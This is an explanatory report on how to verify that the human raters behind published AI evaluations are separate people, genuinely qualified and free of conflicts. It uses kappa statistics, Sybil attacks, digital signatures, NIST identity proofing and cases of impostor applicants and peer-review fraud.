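# Verifying that the human raters in AI evaluations are distinct, qualified and independent

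## What it means to say that raters are independent and qualified

In many evaluations of AI systems, a developer or an outside researcher asks people to score a system's outputs, then publishes the scores with a line or two about who those people were. Often they are described as experts, independent, or both. How much weight the scores deserve depends on whether that description is true, and readers often have no other information to judge by. In this report, "rater" means anyone who does this scoring, including people whom papers call annotators, graders, coders or evaluators.

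### How a human-rated evaluation works

The designers begin with items, the questions or tasks that the system must handle. The system's responses are its outputs. Raters score these using a guide that describes what to look for and which scale to use. The design also includes rater slots, such as "rater B", and one person should fill each slot. The designers then combine the ratings into a result, for instance by taking the majority verdict on each item and counting the items that the system got right.

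*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) followed this pattern, using 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering tool. The researchers collected answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models, and 149 practising US physicians compared the answers two at a time. For each pair, the physicians judged which answer was more accurate, more useful in the clinic, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete, on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". They were blinded, meaning they did not know which systems they were comparing. The researchers then calculated each system's win difference, which is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. Among raters who saw the answers without citations, OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy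 was plus 24.7 percentage points and GPT-5.5's was minus 21.1.

The number of ratings per item varies widely. In that study, each question received 1.9 on average. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) sampled each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three experts compare every sample with a human professional's version, for a total of nine comparisons per task and model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) puts the usual number at one to five raters per item. Its simulations, which drew on data about subjective matters such as toxicity, suggest that more than ten are often necessary to capture the range of opinion, although extra items help more than extra raters when the only aim is to match a majority verdict. Reporting only the majority verdict also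 makes a three-to-nothing vote look the same as a two-to-one vote, and with three raters per item, anyone who controls two of the slots decides every item.

### Why developers still use people

Language models can score answers faster and more cheaply than people, and researchers commonly use them as judges, but human ratings remain the standard for checking them. When Feng and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to the three general-purpose models, the models generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but ranked the others differently. The rank correlation with the physicians (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse) averaged 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. These figures are coarse because there were only four systems to rank, so swapping two neighbours changes tau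 by about 0.33. Patwardhan and colleagues found a narrower gap. Their automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. They still recommend human experts and do not treat the grader as a full substitute.

Some commercial decisions rest on such ratings. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) sets out a procedure for deciding whether a company should reject an AI workflow, accept it on conditions or scale it up. At least two blinded experts grade each task and a third adjudicates. In a pilot at a global bank, human graders checked whether draft credit memos used the passages they cited. The best model's memos did so for 88% of citations, above the required 70%. To reduce the number of human ratings needed, the procedure can also have a model score every output and experts score a random subset, then use the average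 gap between the two on that subset to correct the overall figure. Any systematic error in the human ratings therefore passes into the whole estimate, including the part that covers outputs no person read.

Other results become part of public debate. Patwardhan and colleagues present theirs as evidence about AI's possible effect on the economy. Their headline figure in 2025 was that experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than the human professional's.

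### One sentence, four claims

An invented example makes the difficulty easier to handle. A company sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions about heart disease. In its evaluation report the company writes that three independent cardiologists each scored 200 of the chatbot's answers. They marked every answer acceptable or unacceptable. The design has three slots, A, B and C, and the data file holds 600 ratings. The company's sentence makes four claims:

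- The raters are three people.
- They are cardiologists.
- None of them has a stake in the result.
- None of them influenced another.

A stake, or conflict of interest, is a financial, professional or personal tie that gives a rater a reason to prefer one result. The company has not specified whether "independent" means that raters have no stake, that they are free from influence, or both.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. In each of the following cases, which are also invented, exactly one of the claims is true.

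| Who filled slots A, B and C | Three people | Cardiologists | No stake | No influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the company's sales staff, who agreed the scores in a group chat | True | False | False | False |
| Two cardiologists with shares in the company, who used three accounts and discussed every answer | False | True | False | False |
| Two law students with no tie to the company, who used three accounts and settled the scores together | False | False | True | False |
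| The company's head of marketing, working alone with three accounts | False | False | False | True |

In the last row, the claim of independence is true only because a person working alone has no other rater to influence, so the claim is useless. A user of the evaluation needs slot independence, which means that different people fill the slots and that neither another rater nor an unintended shared source shaped any of the ratings. The shared source could be a language model. If three honest cardiologists each paste the chatbot's answers into the same model and copy its verdicts, they haven't influenced one another, but all 600 ratings come from that model. A common scoring guide doesn't break slot independence, because the design intends the raters to share it.

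Published evaluations contain milder versions of these problems. Feng and colleagues had good evidence that their raters were experts. They recruited from a commercial database of US physicians, took each person's specialty from the national provider registry and matched the questions to it. It is less clear whether the raters had a stake in the result, because OpenEvidence, whose product won, emailed the invitations, ran the data collection and paid the physicians. However, no author is affiliated with the company, and the statistician did not know which system was which. OpenEvidence also led on accuracy among raters who had no account with it, with a win difference of 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 among account holders. A rater who cannot tell which answer is the sponsor's can do little to favour it, so the payments alone are weak grounds for suspicion.

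Removing model names may not be enough to blind raters. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the names from the files but left style and content unchanged, and they concede that experts may have recognised the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

A rater can be qualified to judge some items but not others. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients across 41 scenarios. The gastroenterologist among them gave no preference on 22 of the 41, marking them "comparable", and most of those were cases outside gastroenterology. All three raters were real doctors and different people. A cardiologist who treats heart rhythm disorders could be in much the same position with an answer about congenital heart defects, and the company's sentence would still be accurate.

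Raters often influence each other without any bad faith. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) name two common practices that break independence: asking raters to discuss their judgements and decide by majority vote, and letting them consult each other when the guide does not cover a case. The most knowledgeable raters available are also sometimes the least independent. Artstein and Poesio relay a warning that experts who have long collaborated on a project may agree because they know what the research is for, so other people following the same written instructions could not reproduce their ratings.

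### What agreement between raters can establish

Designers commonly report inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same item the same rating. The plain percentage misleads, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

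Suppose that raters A and B in the cardiology example each marked 150 of the 200 answers acceptable and 50 unacceptable. They both chose "acceptable" for 130 answers and "unacceptable" for 30, and disagreed on the other 40. Then p_o is 160/200, or 0.80. By chance they would both choose "acceptable" with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and "unacceptable" with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so p_e is 0.625. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. This is "moderate" on a widely used scale, which the University of York teaching page *Measurement in Health and Disease* reproduces with the caution that it is only a guide.

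The correction does catch some empty ratings. The same page gives an example of an observer who always answers "no". He agrees with a colleague on 80% of the cases only because the colleague often says "no" too, and kappa is zero.

Kappa does not show whether one person filled all three rater slots. If that person gives each answer the same score every time, p_o is 1 and kappa is (1 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 1, the highest possible value, for A and B and for every other pair. (The person has to use both categories at least once, or the formula divides zero by zero.) The evaluation then has one rater instead of three, and the copied ratings add no information.

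A careful cheat would avoid a perfect score. Suppose that the same person, when filling slot B, changes ten answers from acceptable to unacceptable and ten from unacceptable to acceptable. Then p_o is 0.90 and kappa is about 0.73, which is above the minimum of 0.6 that Ali and colleagues require before a metric can count towards a deployment decision.

Genuine experts may well have a lower kappa than the invented 0.73. The physicians recruited for Feng and colleagues' study came within one step of each other on the five-point scale about three times in four. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the dimensions and 0.09 on verifiability. These values are not directly comparable with 0.73, because five-point preferences are harder to match than a choice between two categories, but a low kappa is poor evidence that raters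 are unqualified. In *Think Like a Doctor*, kappa for the three physicians was −0.06 despite substantial raw agreement, because their stated preferences mostly went the same way. When one category dominates, chance agreement is so high that raw agreement has little room to exceed it.

Kappa cannot detect the single rater because it measures agreement beyond what two people making unrelated choices would reach, whether the cause is a clear scoring guide, similar training, copying or one person with two accounts. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require the data for any such statistic to come from "different observers working independently of each other". Once someone has established that, agreement is evidence that the raters understood the guide in the same way. They may still be wrong, since, as Artstein and Poesio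 point out, two observers can share a prejudice.

### Five views on what evidence is enough

Support for the four claims therefore has to come from something besides agreement, and there are five main views about what that should be. The first is that signed declarations and a documented procedure are enough, though a declaration shows only what someone was willing to state. The second is that a third party should check each rater against outside records, such as identity documents and medical registers. The third is that the ratings themselves should be tested, because someone who correctly scores items with known answers has the expertise that matters, whatever their diploma. The fourth favors cryptographic schemes that offer anonymous proof that each account belongs to a different person, though this doesn't establish the raters' expertise or interests. The fifth puts control over recruitment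 and pay first, because a developer that chooses the raters and can drop them has influence over the result even when every rater is a real and well-qualified cardiologist.

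## The view that declarations and documented procedures are enough

Most published evaluations already rely on declarations and documented procedures. The raters state who they are and what interests they have, or the researchers do so for them. The designers describe how they recruited, instructed and blinded the raters, and readers decide how much to believe. Nobody outside the project checks these statements, which makes them self-attestation. Few researchers defend the practice at length, but there is a good case for it.

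### The case for taking raters at their word

Most raters probably are who they claim to be. A researcher who needs three raters can usually find them, and inventing one would risk a career to save a modest fee. If cheating is rare, nearly all the effort put into checks goes to checking people who have done nothing wrong.

Checks also cost money, which is a serious objection for cheap crowd work but a weak one for expert panels. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, paid online workers £1.60, or about $2, for a batch of comparisons that took eight minutes. For the professional tasks in GDPval, an expert's first review took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86 at median wages. If an identity check costs $10, that is five times the online worker's pay for a batch but only about 12% of the cost of one expert review, and an expert may do many reviews after a single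 check.

Raters lose some privacy too. Someone who gives a large company's product a low score may not want the company to know. Patwardhan and colleagues removed information from their published tasks that could identify the experts who wrote them. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026), a study of how chatbots with memory draw out personal details, omits all demographic information about the eight people in its pilot because those details could have identified individuals in so small a group. Evaluation panels often have only three members, so a description detailed enough to be checked may also identify them.

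Finally, readers who doubt a well-described evaluation can repeat it. Arvan and Parde did so for a 2021 experiment by Hosking and Lapata, in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a question with two machine-written paraphrases and chose the one closer in meaning. The new study used another marketplace, Prolific, and admitted workers from two more countries. On a scale from −100 (never preferred) to 100 (always preferred), the four systems originally scored 58, −6, −12 and −39. In the repeat they scored 57, 1, −13 and −45, which preserved their order. One person with several accounts could have distorted the first study, but the distorted results would be unlikely to match those from a second group of workers, so readers can trust the ranking without knowing who the first workers were.

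Readers can check an evaluation by repeating it when raters are cheap and plentiful. For example, any fluent English speaker can compare two paraphrases. But repeating GDPval for a single model takes 1,980 comparisons of over an hour each, or roughly a year of full-time work spread over 44 occupations. Few readers could pay for that, so most still have to judge the original report.

### What reports leave out

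Papers often report too little about their human evaluations for readers to judge them. Arvan and Parde summarise two surveys of research on language systems. Howcroft and colleagues (2020) found more than 200 terms for the qualities that raters scored in 165 papers that used human evaluation. About two-thirds of the papers did not define those qualities, and many omitted basic facts about the participants. Belz and colleagues (2023) found that only about 13% of 177 papers had enough accessible information for someone to reproduce the evaluation with confidence.

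Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz designed the Human Evaluation Datasheet to deal with this problem, drawing on earlier templates for describing datasets and models. They circulated it in 2021 and presented it at a workshop in 2022, and Belz and Craig Thomson published a revised version in 2024. Researchers who complete it state how many evaluators they used, whether the evaluators were experts, whether they were paid, whether the authors knew them beforehand and whether any author was among them. They also describe recruitment, training and quality checks. Arvan and Parde published a completed datasheet for their own study.

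A standard form helps because a blank field is easier to notice than a sentence missing from a paper. A researcher who must choose between "includes authors" and "does not include authors" can no longer omit the information and would have to lie to hide it. But the researcher still fills in the form alone, and readers can't tell a false entry from a true one by looking at it.

Full reporting must also include the ratings themselves so that readers can examine them. Hosking and Lapata hid attention checks in each batch of their 2021 experiment, such as a "paraphrase" with an entirely different meaning. The reproduction team contacted them and obtained this information, along with the exact texts and the interface. The original workers' individual responses were not available, so nobody can now calculate how far those workers agreed or look for two accounts that gave suspiciously similar answers.

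### What current papers state about their raters

Patwardhan and colleagues describe unusually thorough vetting. Experts who joined GDPval needed at least four years in their occupation and a résumé showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They averaged 14 years of experience. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants to contribute tasks.

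However, these rules appear in the account of how OpenAI recruited people to write the tasks. OpenAI brought in "additional occupational experts" for the grading, and the paper does not state that they went through the same vetting. They may well have, since the interview and the other steps were conditions for joining the project. Neither the main text nor the appendices mention a check for one person grading the same sample under two accounts, or for conflicts of interest, although the models came from four competing companies and a grader could have had shares in, or a contract with, any of them. OpenAI probably held records that could settle both matters, including the grading times that its monitoring software logged, but readers have only the paper's description.

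The reported 71% agreement between graders is hard to interpret as evidence of expertise, partly because it is not corrected for chance. Each verdict scored 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their scores. Two graders who tossed coins would reach 50%. Chance agreement is higher for weak models, which nearly always lose. Two graders who ignored the files, never declared a tie and each chose the human's work seven times in eight would agree about 78% of the time.

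Because Patwardhan and colleagues admit in GDPval that their blinding may have failed, readers can allow for the possibility that some graders favoured one company. Readers probably need to allow for little bias here, because the best score went to a model from Anthropic rather than one of OpenAI's own.

Other papers give much less detail. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 36 "expert annotators with backgrounds in writing" score machine-written texts from 1 to 5. The main text adds that the annotators received training and refers readers to an appendix for their expertise. A background in writing could mean a career as a novelist or a degree in literature. The researchers used the ratings to show that their automatic judge could be trusted, then used that judge to compare 14 models. Several of the researchers work at Z.ai, which makes one of those models, GLM-4.7. The main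 text does not state whether any annotator had a tie to the company.

*Deep Academic Survey* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) explicitly rules out ties between its raters and the project. Three people, two senior doctoral researchers and a research scientist, ranked the output of the paper's system, which writes surveys of academic literature, against that of two other systems. None was an author, belonged to the authors' laboratory or a collaborating team, or had helped to build the system or produce the texts. The written instructions told them not to consult one another.

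According to the same account, the paper's "domain experts" were people with research experience in language processing and neighbouring areas of AI, although the 30 topics included solid-state batteries, tumour diagnosis and extreme weather. A reader who saw only the phrase would have assumed broader expertise. This is what supporters want from documentation, since a truthful detail lets readers lower their confidence on nine of the topics and keep it on the rest.

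Xu and colleagues also published every evaluator's ranking for every topic. The second and third evaluators gave identical rankings on 27 of the 30 topics. That would happen if some of the texts were plainly better, or if the two had talked. There is no sign that they talked, but the evidence that they didn't is only an instruction from the researchers, which the evaluators may not have followed. The evaluators were also supposed to read every text in full, which comes to about 4,200 pages per person at the average lengths the paper reports. The description of the evaluation gives no reading times, and an evaluator who skimmed, or who asked a language model for summaries, could have submitted the same rankings.

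Kaneko and colleagues make a more limited claim. The eight research assistants who checked the labels that language models had produced for their study had not helped to design the prompts or analyse the results. Two assistants judged each item independently, in pairs that changed from batch to batch, and a third who had not seen the item settled disagreements. This separates the raters from the analysis but does not establish that they had no tie to the authors, because research assistants can work for the people whose study they are checking.

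Authors sometimes do the human work themselves. In *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI systems can reproduce research code, the twelve researchers who prepared the tasks were "co-authors and annotators". Unit tests and a language model scored the systems, but the researchers wrote the unit tests and so set the standard. The paper discloses this overlap, so readers can take it into account. An undisclosed overlap of the same size would be worse, even if the ratings or tests were identical.

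### What a signature, an address or a timestamp proves

A careful company might publish more than a sentence in a report. In the invented cardiology evaluation, it could add a signed statement from each rater, a contact address and a cryptographic signature on each file of 200 ratings. Whether these are stronger evidence depends on how hard it would be to obtain a second of each without a second rater.

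| Token | What it establishes | What one person needs to get another |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Someone put a name to these words | Another name |
| Pseudonym | The ratings under it belong together, if only one person uses it | Another invented word |
| E-mail address | Someone could read messages sent there | A few minutes with a free provider |
| Self-maintained profile | Someone typed in this career history | Another account and another history |
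| Digital signature | The holder of a certain secret key approved this exact text | Another key, which software makes in under a second |
| Timestamp | The text existed by a certain time | Another file to submit |

Digital signatures are the most impressive of these procedures and the easiest to overrate, because they protect well against tampering but don't establish who signed. The rater's software generates two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. To sign a file, it computes a short fingerprint of the contents, called a hash, and combines this with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the matching secret key produced the signature and that nobody has since changed a rating. But if the company's head of marketing fills rater slots A, B and C using three different keys, all three signatures will be valid. A signature will also be valid if a real cardiologist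 lends her key to an assistant. Linking a key to a particular person requires somebody to check that person's identity, for example against official documents, and the signature relies on that check.

A timestamping service receives the hash of a file, adds the time and signs both. If the company has its ratings timestamped before anyone reveals which answers came from which system, any later change to the ratings will create a mismatch with the signed hash. But the company can timestamp five sets of ratings and publish the one it likes best, and readers won't know about the other four unless the company had to register every set in a public list.

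### Why separate identities do not show separate people

John Douceur of Microsoft Research studied the general problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which considers networks of computers that store copies of one another's files. Copying a file to several machines protects it only if the machines are distinct. In a Sybil attack, one party creates several identities and can then hold every copy. Three rater slots are also a form of redundancy, and they fail in the same way if one person fills all three.

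Douceur assumed that participants know one another only through the messages they exchange and that there is no trusted authority to certify who is who. The remaining way to tell identities apart is to make each one spend something that a single participant has in limited supply, such as computing power, storage or bandwidth. He then proved four results about how far this can go:

- A dishonest participant with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system accepts can pass as ρ participants, rounded down.
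- If the tests do not all take place at the same time, the number of false identities has no limit, because the cheat can reuse the same resources for each one.
- If the system accepts newcomers whom q existing members vouch for, then q dishonest members can introduce as many false identities as they like. A smaller group with enough resources can do the same.
- If the honest participants test newcomers at different times and rely on one another's word, even a cheat with minimal resources can pass as several. With 100 honest participants and three vouchers required, it can pass as 33.

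He concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and close coordination.

The second result applies closely to rater panels. If each of the 200 answers takes three minutes to rate, one slot takes ten hours. Over a two-week deadline, one person can work thirty hours and fill all three slots. The organisers could ask everyone to rate the same answers in the same hour, but a language model lets one person work at three times the normal speed, and then the first result applies.

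Supporters of declarations reply that evaluations are not anonymous networks. A researcher who has met her three raters knows that they are three people, and a hospital that employs them knows that they are cardiologists. In Douceur's terms, the researcher and the hospital are trusted authorities. The reply is sound for the researcher herself, but readers have to take her word. When Xu and colleagues state that their evaluators are three outsiders, the people vouching for them have also built one of the systems in the comparison. In the cardiology case, the seller of the chatbot vouches for the raters. The raters whom a researcher can vouch for from personal acquaintance are also the most likely to have a tie to her.

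### How far a signature should change a reader's mind

Evidence is useful to the extent that honest and dishonest panels differ in their ability to produce it. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds of a duplicate after the evidence = odds before × (chance that a panel with a duplicate produces it ÷ chance that an honest panel produces it)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of panels hide a duplicate, with one person filling at least two slots. Every honest panel will sign a declaration that its members are different people. So will 98% of the panels with a duplicate, because someone who already runs several accounts loses little by signing for each. A stricter check, such as verifying every rater's identity, would pass every honest panel and 10% of those with a duplicate. For 1,000 panels, these numbers give the following result.

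| Evidence | Honest panels that have it | Panels with a duplicate that have it | Share with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Signed declaration | 950 | 49 | 4.9% |
| Stricter check | 950 | 5 | 0.5% |

The signature gives readers almost no new evidence. Adding more signatures does not help, because a person who signs falsely for one rater slot will also sign falsely for another. The stricter check reduces the risk nearly tenfold.

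Real checks make mistakes, however, which gives supporters of declarations a better argument than the one about trust. Suppose the stricter check also flags 5% of honest panels, perhaps because a document has expired or a name has changed. It then flags about 48 honest panels and 45 with a duplicate, so a flagged panel is slightly more likely to be honest. If duplicates are a tenth as common, at 0.5% of panels, it flags about eleven honest panels for each one with a duplicate. The case for declarations is therefore strongest where cheating is very rare and false accusations do serious harm.

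### Where honest majorities were not enough

How common cheating is depends on who can apply and what they gain by it. In *Lie for a Dime* (2017), Jesse Chandler and Gabriele Paolacci ran four studies on Mechanical Turk and found that a substantial number of workers misrepresented themselves to get into paid research, for example about their demographics or the products they owned. Some did so when the advertisement stated the requirement. Others worked out the requirement after being turned away, then changed their answer. Kathryn Sharpe Wessling, Joel Huber and Oded Netzer published five studies the same year with similar results. They also found that the impostors' later answers could differ greatly from those of people who qualified.

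General honesty offers less protection than it seems to, as Chandler and Paolacci's subtitle indicates: *When Most Prescreening Responses Are Honest but Most Study Participants Are Impostors*. An invented example shows how both can be true. Of 10,000 people on a marketplace, 100 are cardiologists, and all of them respond truthfully to an advertisement offering cardiologists good pay. Of the other 9,900, 5% falsely claim to be cardiologists. Those 495 impostors make up 83% of the people who qualify, although only about one in twenty people in the pool lied. The share of impostors rises as the expertise becomes rarer, and expert evaluations require rare expertise.

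Both papers recommend hiding what the study is looking for. Wessling and colleagues suggest asking about people's characteristics in a first survey, with no sign that any answer will lead to further pay, and inviting only those who qualify to a second. This still relies on self-attestation but removes the reason to lie. The method is cheap, and anyone recruiting raters from an open marketplace could use it. It offers less protection with well-paid specialist work, because applicants can guess that claiming a medical qualification will lead to paid work later.

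These findings come from open marketplaces, where anonymous strangers apply for small payments, so we can infer little from them about three evaluators whom a researcher chose by name. Scientific peer review is a closer comparison, since an editor asks specialists with no stake in a paper to judge it independently. In July 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 papers from the *Journal of Vibration and Control* after an investigation that had begun the previous year. SAGE found that a researcher in Taiwan had created several accounts in the journal's online reviewing system under different e-mail addresses. It linked him to a ring of up to 130 accounts with invented or borrowed identities. At least once, he had reviewed his own paper under an alias.

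The journal had a documented procedure and had apparently followed it. Every reviewer, including the false ones, had a name and a working e-mail address, and the editor could write to them and get an answer. A working address showed only that someone could reply, but the editor took it as evidence of who that person was. A borrowed name made the deception harder to detect, because anyone who looked it up would have found a real scientist with the right expertise.

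### What declarations still do

The *Journal of Vibration and Control* case also shows why records are useful. They did not prevent the fraud, but they made it possible to prove, because the false accounts left enough traces for SAGE to connect them later. Connecting them would have been much harder if the journal had kept only an editor's assurance that two independent experts had approved each paper.

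A declaration has the same use if it is specific enough to be proved false. "Independent expert" is too vague. Each cardiology rater could instead sign a statement like this: "I alone filled slot B, I am licensed as a cardiologist under this number, I have no shares in the company and have received nothing from it except my fee, and I did not discuss the answers with another rater or enter them into a language model." A medical register, share register, payment record or saved chat could later contradict any part of it. The digital signature is then useful, because a rater whose key is already tied to her name cannot easily deny having made the statement, and the timestamp shows that nobody rewrote it after a problem emerged.

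Specific statements can also deter dishonest panels. If a false statement meant repaying the fee and losing a professional licence, more of them might refuse to sign. If 60% of panels with a duplicate still signed, instead of 98%, the share of signed panels that have one would fall from 5% to about 3%. The gain is modest but costs almost nothing, and it comes from the penalty, since the signature is the same in both cases.

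Declarations are enough only if someone can check them. Xu and colleagues' statement that no evaluator belonged to their laboratory is precise enough to check against a staff list, but they do not name the evaluators, so only someone who has the names could do it. Researchers who want to protect their raters' privacy could deposit the names with a journal or another outside body, which would look at them only in a dispute. Even then, only real people can be penalised for false declarations. If the company invented its second cardiologist, no one can sue her or take away her licence, and only the company can be held to what it declared.

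## The view that raters should be checked against outside records

Nobody can penalise an invented rater, so there is a good case for checking who the raters are before they begin. On this view, a claim about a rater counts as verified only when a source that the rater does not control confirms it. A medical register can verify that a rater is a doctor, because doctors can't simply add themselves to it, but a LinkedIn profile can't verify a career history that the rater wrote.

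In the invented cardiology evaluation, the company that sells the chatbot shouldn't do the checking, because it would like all three raters to pass. An outside firm could do it, or a rater marketplace (a company that recruits raters for AI developers and researchers), though a marketplace also earns more when more of its applicants pass. The checker has to find out who each applicant is, whether they are a cardiologist and whether they already have another account.

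### Establishing who the applicant is

Banks and government offices have long had to check strangers' identities, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written detailed rules for it, currently published as *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025). NIST wrote them mainly for federal agencies and the companies that check identities on their behalf, but a rater marketplace could adopt them too. The procedure, called identity proofing, aims to establish that an applicant is a particular real person. Suppose the applicant for slot B gives the name Anna Weber.

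1. The checker collects evidence. Weber supplies her name, date of birth, address and a government number, and photographs her driving licence. Together these have to single out one person.
2. The checker validates the evidence. Software or a trained inspector looks for security features and signs of tampering, and the checker compares the details with the records of the licensing authority or another regulated source.
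3. The checker matches the applicant to the evidence. Weber appears on camera, and software or an inspector compares her face with the portrait on the licence.

NIST grades identity evidence by how careful the issuer is and how hard the evidence is to forge. An account with a bank or phone company can count as "fair". "Strong" evidence carries a portrait or another biometric, and a regulator or public body oversees the issuer. "Superior" evidence also carries the issuer's digital signature, as the chip in a modern passport does. NIST also defines three identity assurance levels.

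| Level | How the applicant appears | Evidence | What it should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Online or on site, with or without an inspector | One piece, fair or better | Mass automated sign-ups and invented identities |
| 2 | Online or on site, with or without an inspector | One superior piece, two strong pieces, or one strong and one fair | Basic forgeries, stolen documents and targeted deception |
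| 3 | On site, with an inspector in the room or on a video link to a controlled kiosk | The same as level 2, plus a biometric sample that the checker keeps | More advanced forgery, theft and deception |

An evaluation report that states only that its raters passed level 2 doesn't tell readers whether anyone compared each rater's face with a photograph. At this level, NIST allows the checker to mail a code to the applicant's confirmed address instead and ask the applicant to return it, though it warns that relatives and close associates can intercept the letter. Checkers must record which method they used, so the report could easily include it.

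The checks also make mistakes. NIST allows document scanners to accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. It allows face-matching software to accept up to one impostor in 10,000 and reject up to one genuine applicant in 100. If a system only just meets these limits, about 11% of honest cardiologists with one scanned document would fail at the first attempt (1 − 0.90 × 0.99). NIST therefore encourages checkers to provide trained staff who can consider other evidence. Good commercial systems may do much better than the limits.

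The figure of one impostor in 10,000 applies only to someone who presents a stranger's unaltered document. A forger who replaces the portrait with his own will match it. Microsoft has observed North Korean workers using AI tools to put their own portraits on stolen identity documents. These workers take remote jobs under false names to earn money for their government. Much of the recent evidence about failed identity checks comes from investigations of them.

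The best defence against a replaced portrait is to compare the applicant's face with the issuer's photograph or with the signed copy on a passport chip, where any change would invalidate the signature. NIST permits these comparisons but also accepts one with the printed portrait, so two checks at the same level can offer very different protection.

Attackers can also use an injection attack, in which they feed a recorded or generated video into the connection as if it came from the applicant's camera. NIST requires checkers to look for injected video and, in live video sessions, to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face. It concedes that the available defences don't cover every case. Meeting the applicant in person removes this problem, but few raters would make the trip for a small fee.

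### Linking the applicant to a qualification

Identity proofing can establish that a rater is Anna Weber, but NIST's guidelines don't cover what she is qualified to do. The checker needs other records to verify her qualifications.

A licence register shows that a cardiologist with the applicant's stated name exists, but not that the applicant is that cardiologist. If the register publishes a name, a licence number and a city, an impostor can look up and supply all three. NIST treats personal data in general the same way. It does not accept knowledge of a Social Security number as evidence of identity, and it bans checkers from verifying people through questions about their personal history.

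The link therefore has to come from something the applicant could not copy from the entry. Once the checker has verified Weber's identity, her confirmed date of birth can help distinguish her from other doctors with the same name. A stronger method adapts the posted code. The checker sends a code to an address or telephone number that the register or employer already holds for the cardiologist, and the applicant has to return it. If a stranger has applied in Weber's name, the real Weber receives the code and learns that someone is impersonating her.

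| Record | What it can confirm | How to link the applicant to it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence register | A doctor of this name may practise | Match the date of birth, or send a code to the address on file |
| Specialist certification | That doctor has qualified in cardiology | Match the licence number and date of birth |
| University records | Someone of this name received the degree | Match the date of birth and any former name |
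| Employer | Someone of this name works there as a cardiologist | Ring the hospital's published number and ask for the doctor |
| Publications | Someone of this name writes about heart disease | Send a code to the author's address printed in an article |

A checker in the United States would usually want both of the first two records, because a medical licence there does not by itself show that a doctor has trained in cardiology. Some official sources also contain self-reported information, such as clinicians' specialties in the national provider registry that Feng and colleagues used. Few doctors have a reason to lie there, but on this view the registry would still rank below certification by a specialist board.

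Ordinary background checks often don't establish that the applicant is the person whose records are being checked. Nisos, a security company that investigates employment fraud, notes that these checks confirm that a name matches a Social Security number, that a university issued the degree and that the employer exists. An impostor who uses a real person's details largely passes. Nisos played along with one such applicant, who had taken the identity of a Florida resident, and asked where to send a laptop. The applicant gave an address that differed from the one on the résumé and had no connection to the resident.

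References are unreliable if the applicant supplies the telephone number. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, groups that place workers under false names use their own members as referees. The checker should find the employer's number independently, but even a truthful employer may unknowingly vouch for an impostor. Okta, which sells login software, investigated an applicant who had presented someone else's LinkedIn profile as their own. The profile had almost 200 connections and several endorsements that looked authentic, and its real owner had worked for the listed organisation until recently. A call to that organisation would have confirmed the job without exposing the impostor, unless it also put the checker in touch with the real person.

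Interviews have similar weaknesses. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that an accomplice may appear on camera while the real worker blames technical trouble and moves the discussion to a phone or chat. Applicants in a group that the security company Recorded Future studied spoke for themselves, but ITPro's *The scale of PurpleDelta's operation is easy to miss* reports that they copied transcribed interview questions into ChatGPT and read out the replies, sometimes including its mistakes. OpenAI required GDPval's task writers to pass a video interview and a background check. These are better than a declaration alone, but a determined impostor might have passed both.

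### Finding one person behind two accounts

Checking each applicant's identity separately does not prevent one person from enrolling twice, perhaps with a second set of documents. A marketplace can look for duplicates by comparing each new applicant with everyone it has already enrolled. Three kinds of information are useful for this comparison.

| What matches | Innocent explanation | How a cheat avoids a match |
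|---|---|---|
| Face | Twins, or strangers who look alike | Have somebody else appear at the second check |
| Device | Doctors who share a hospital computer | Use another laptop, or software that imitates one |
| Payment account | A couple with a joint account | Open or borrow another account |

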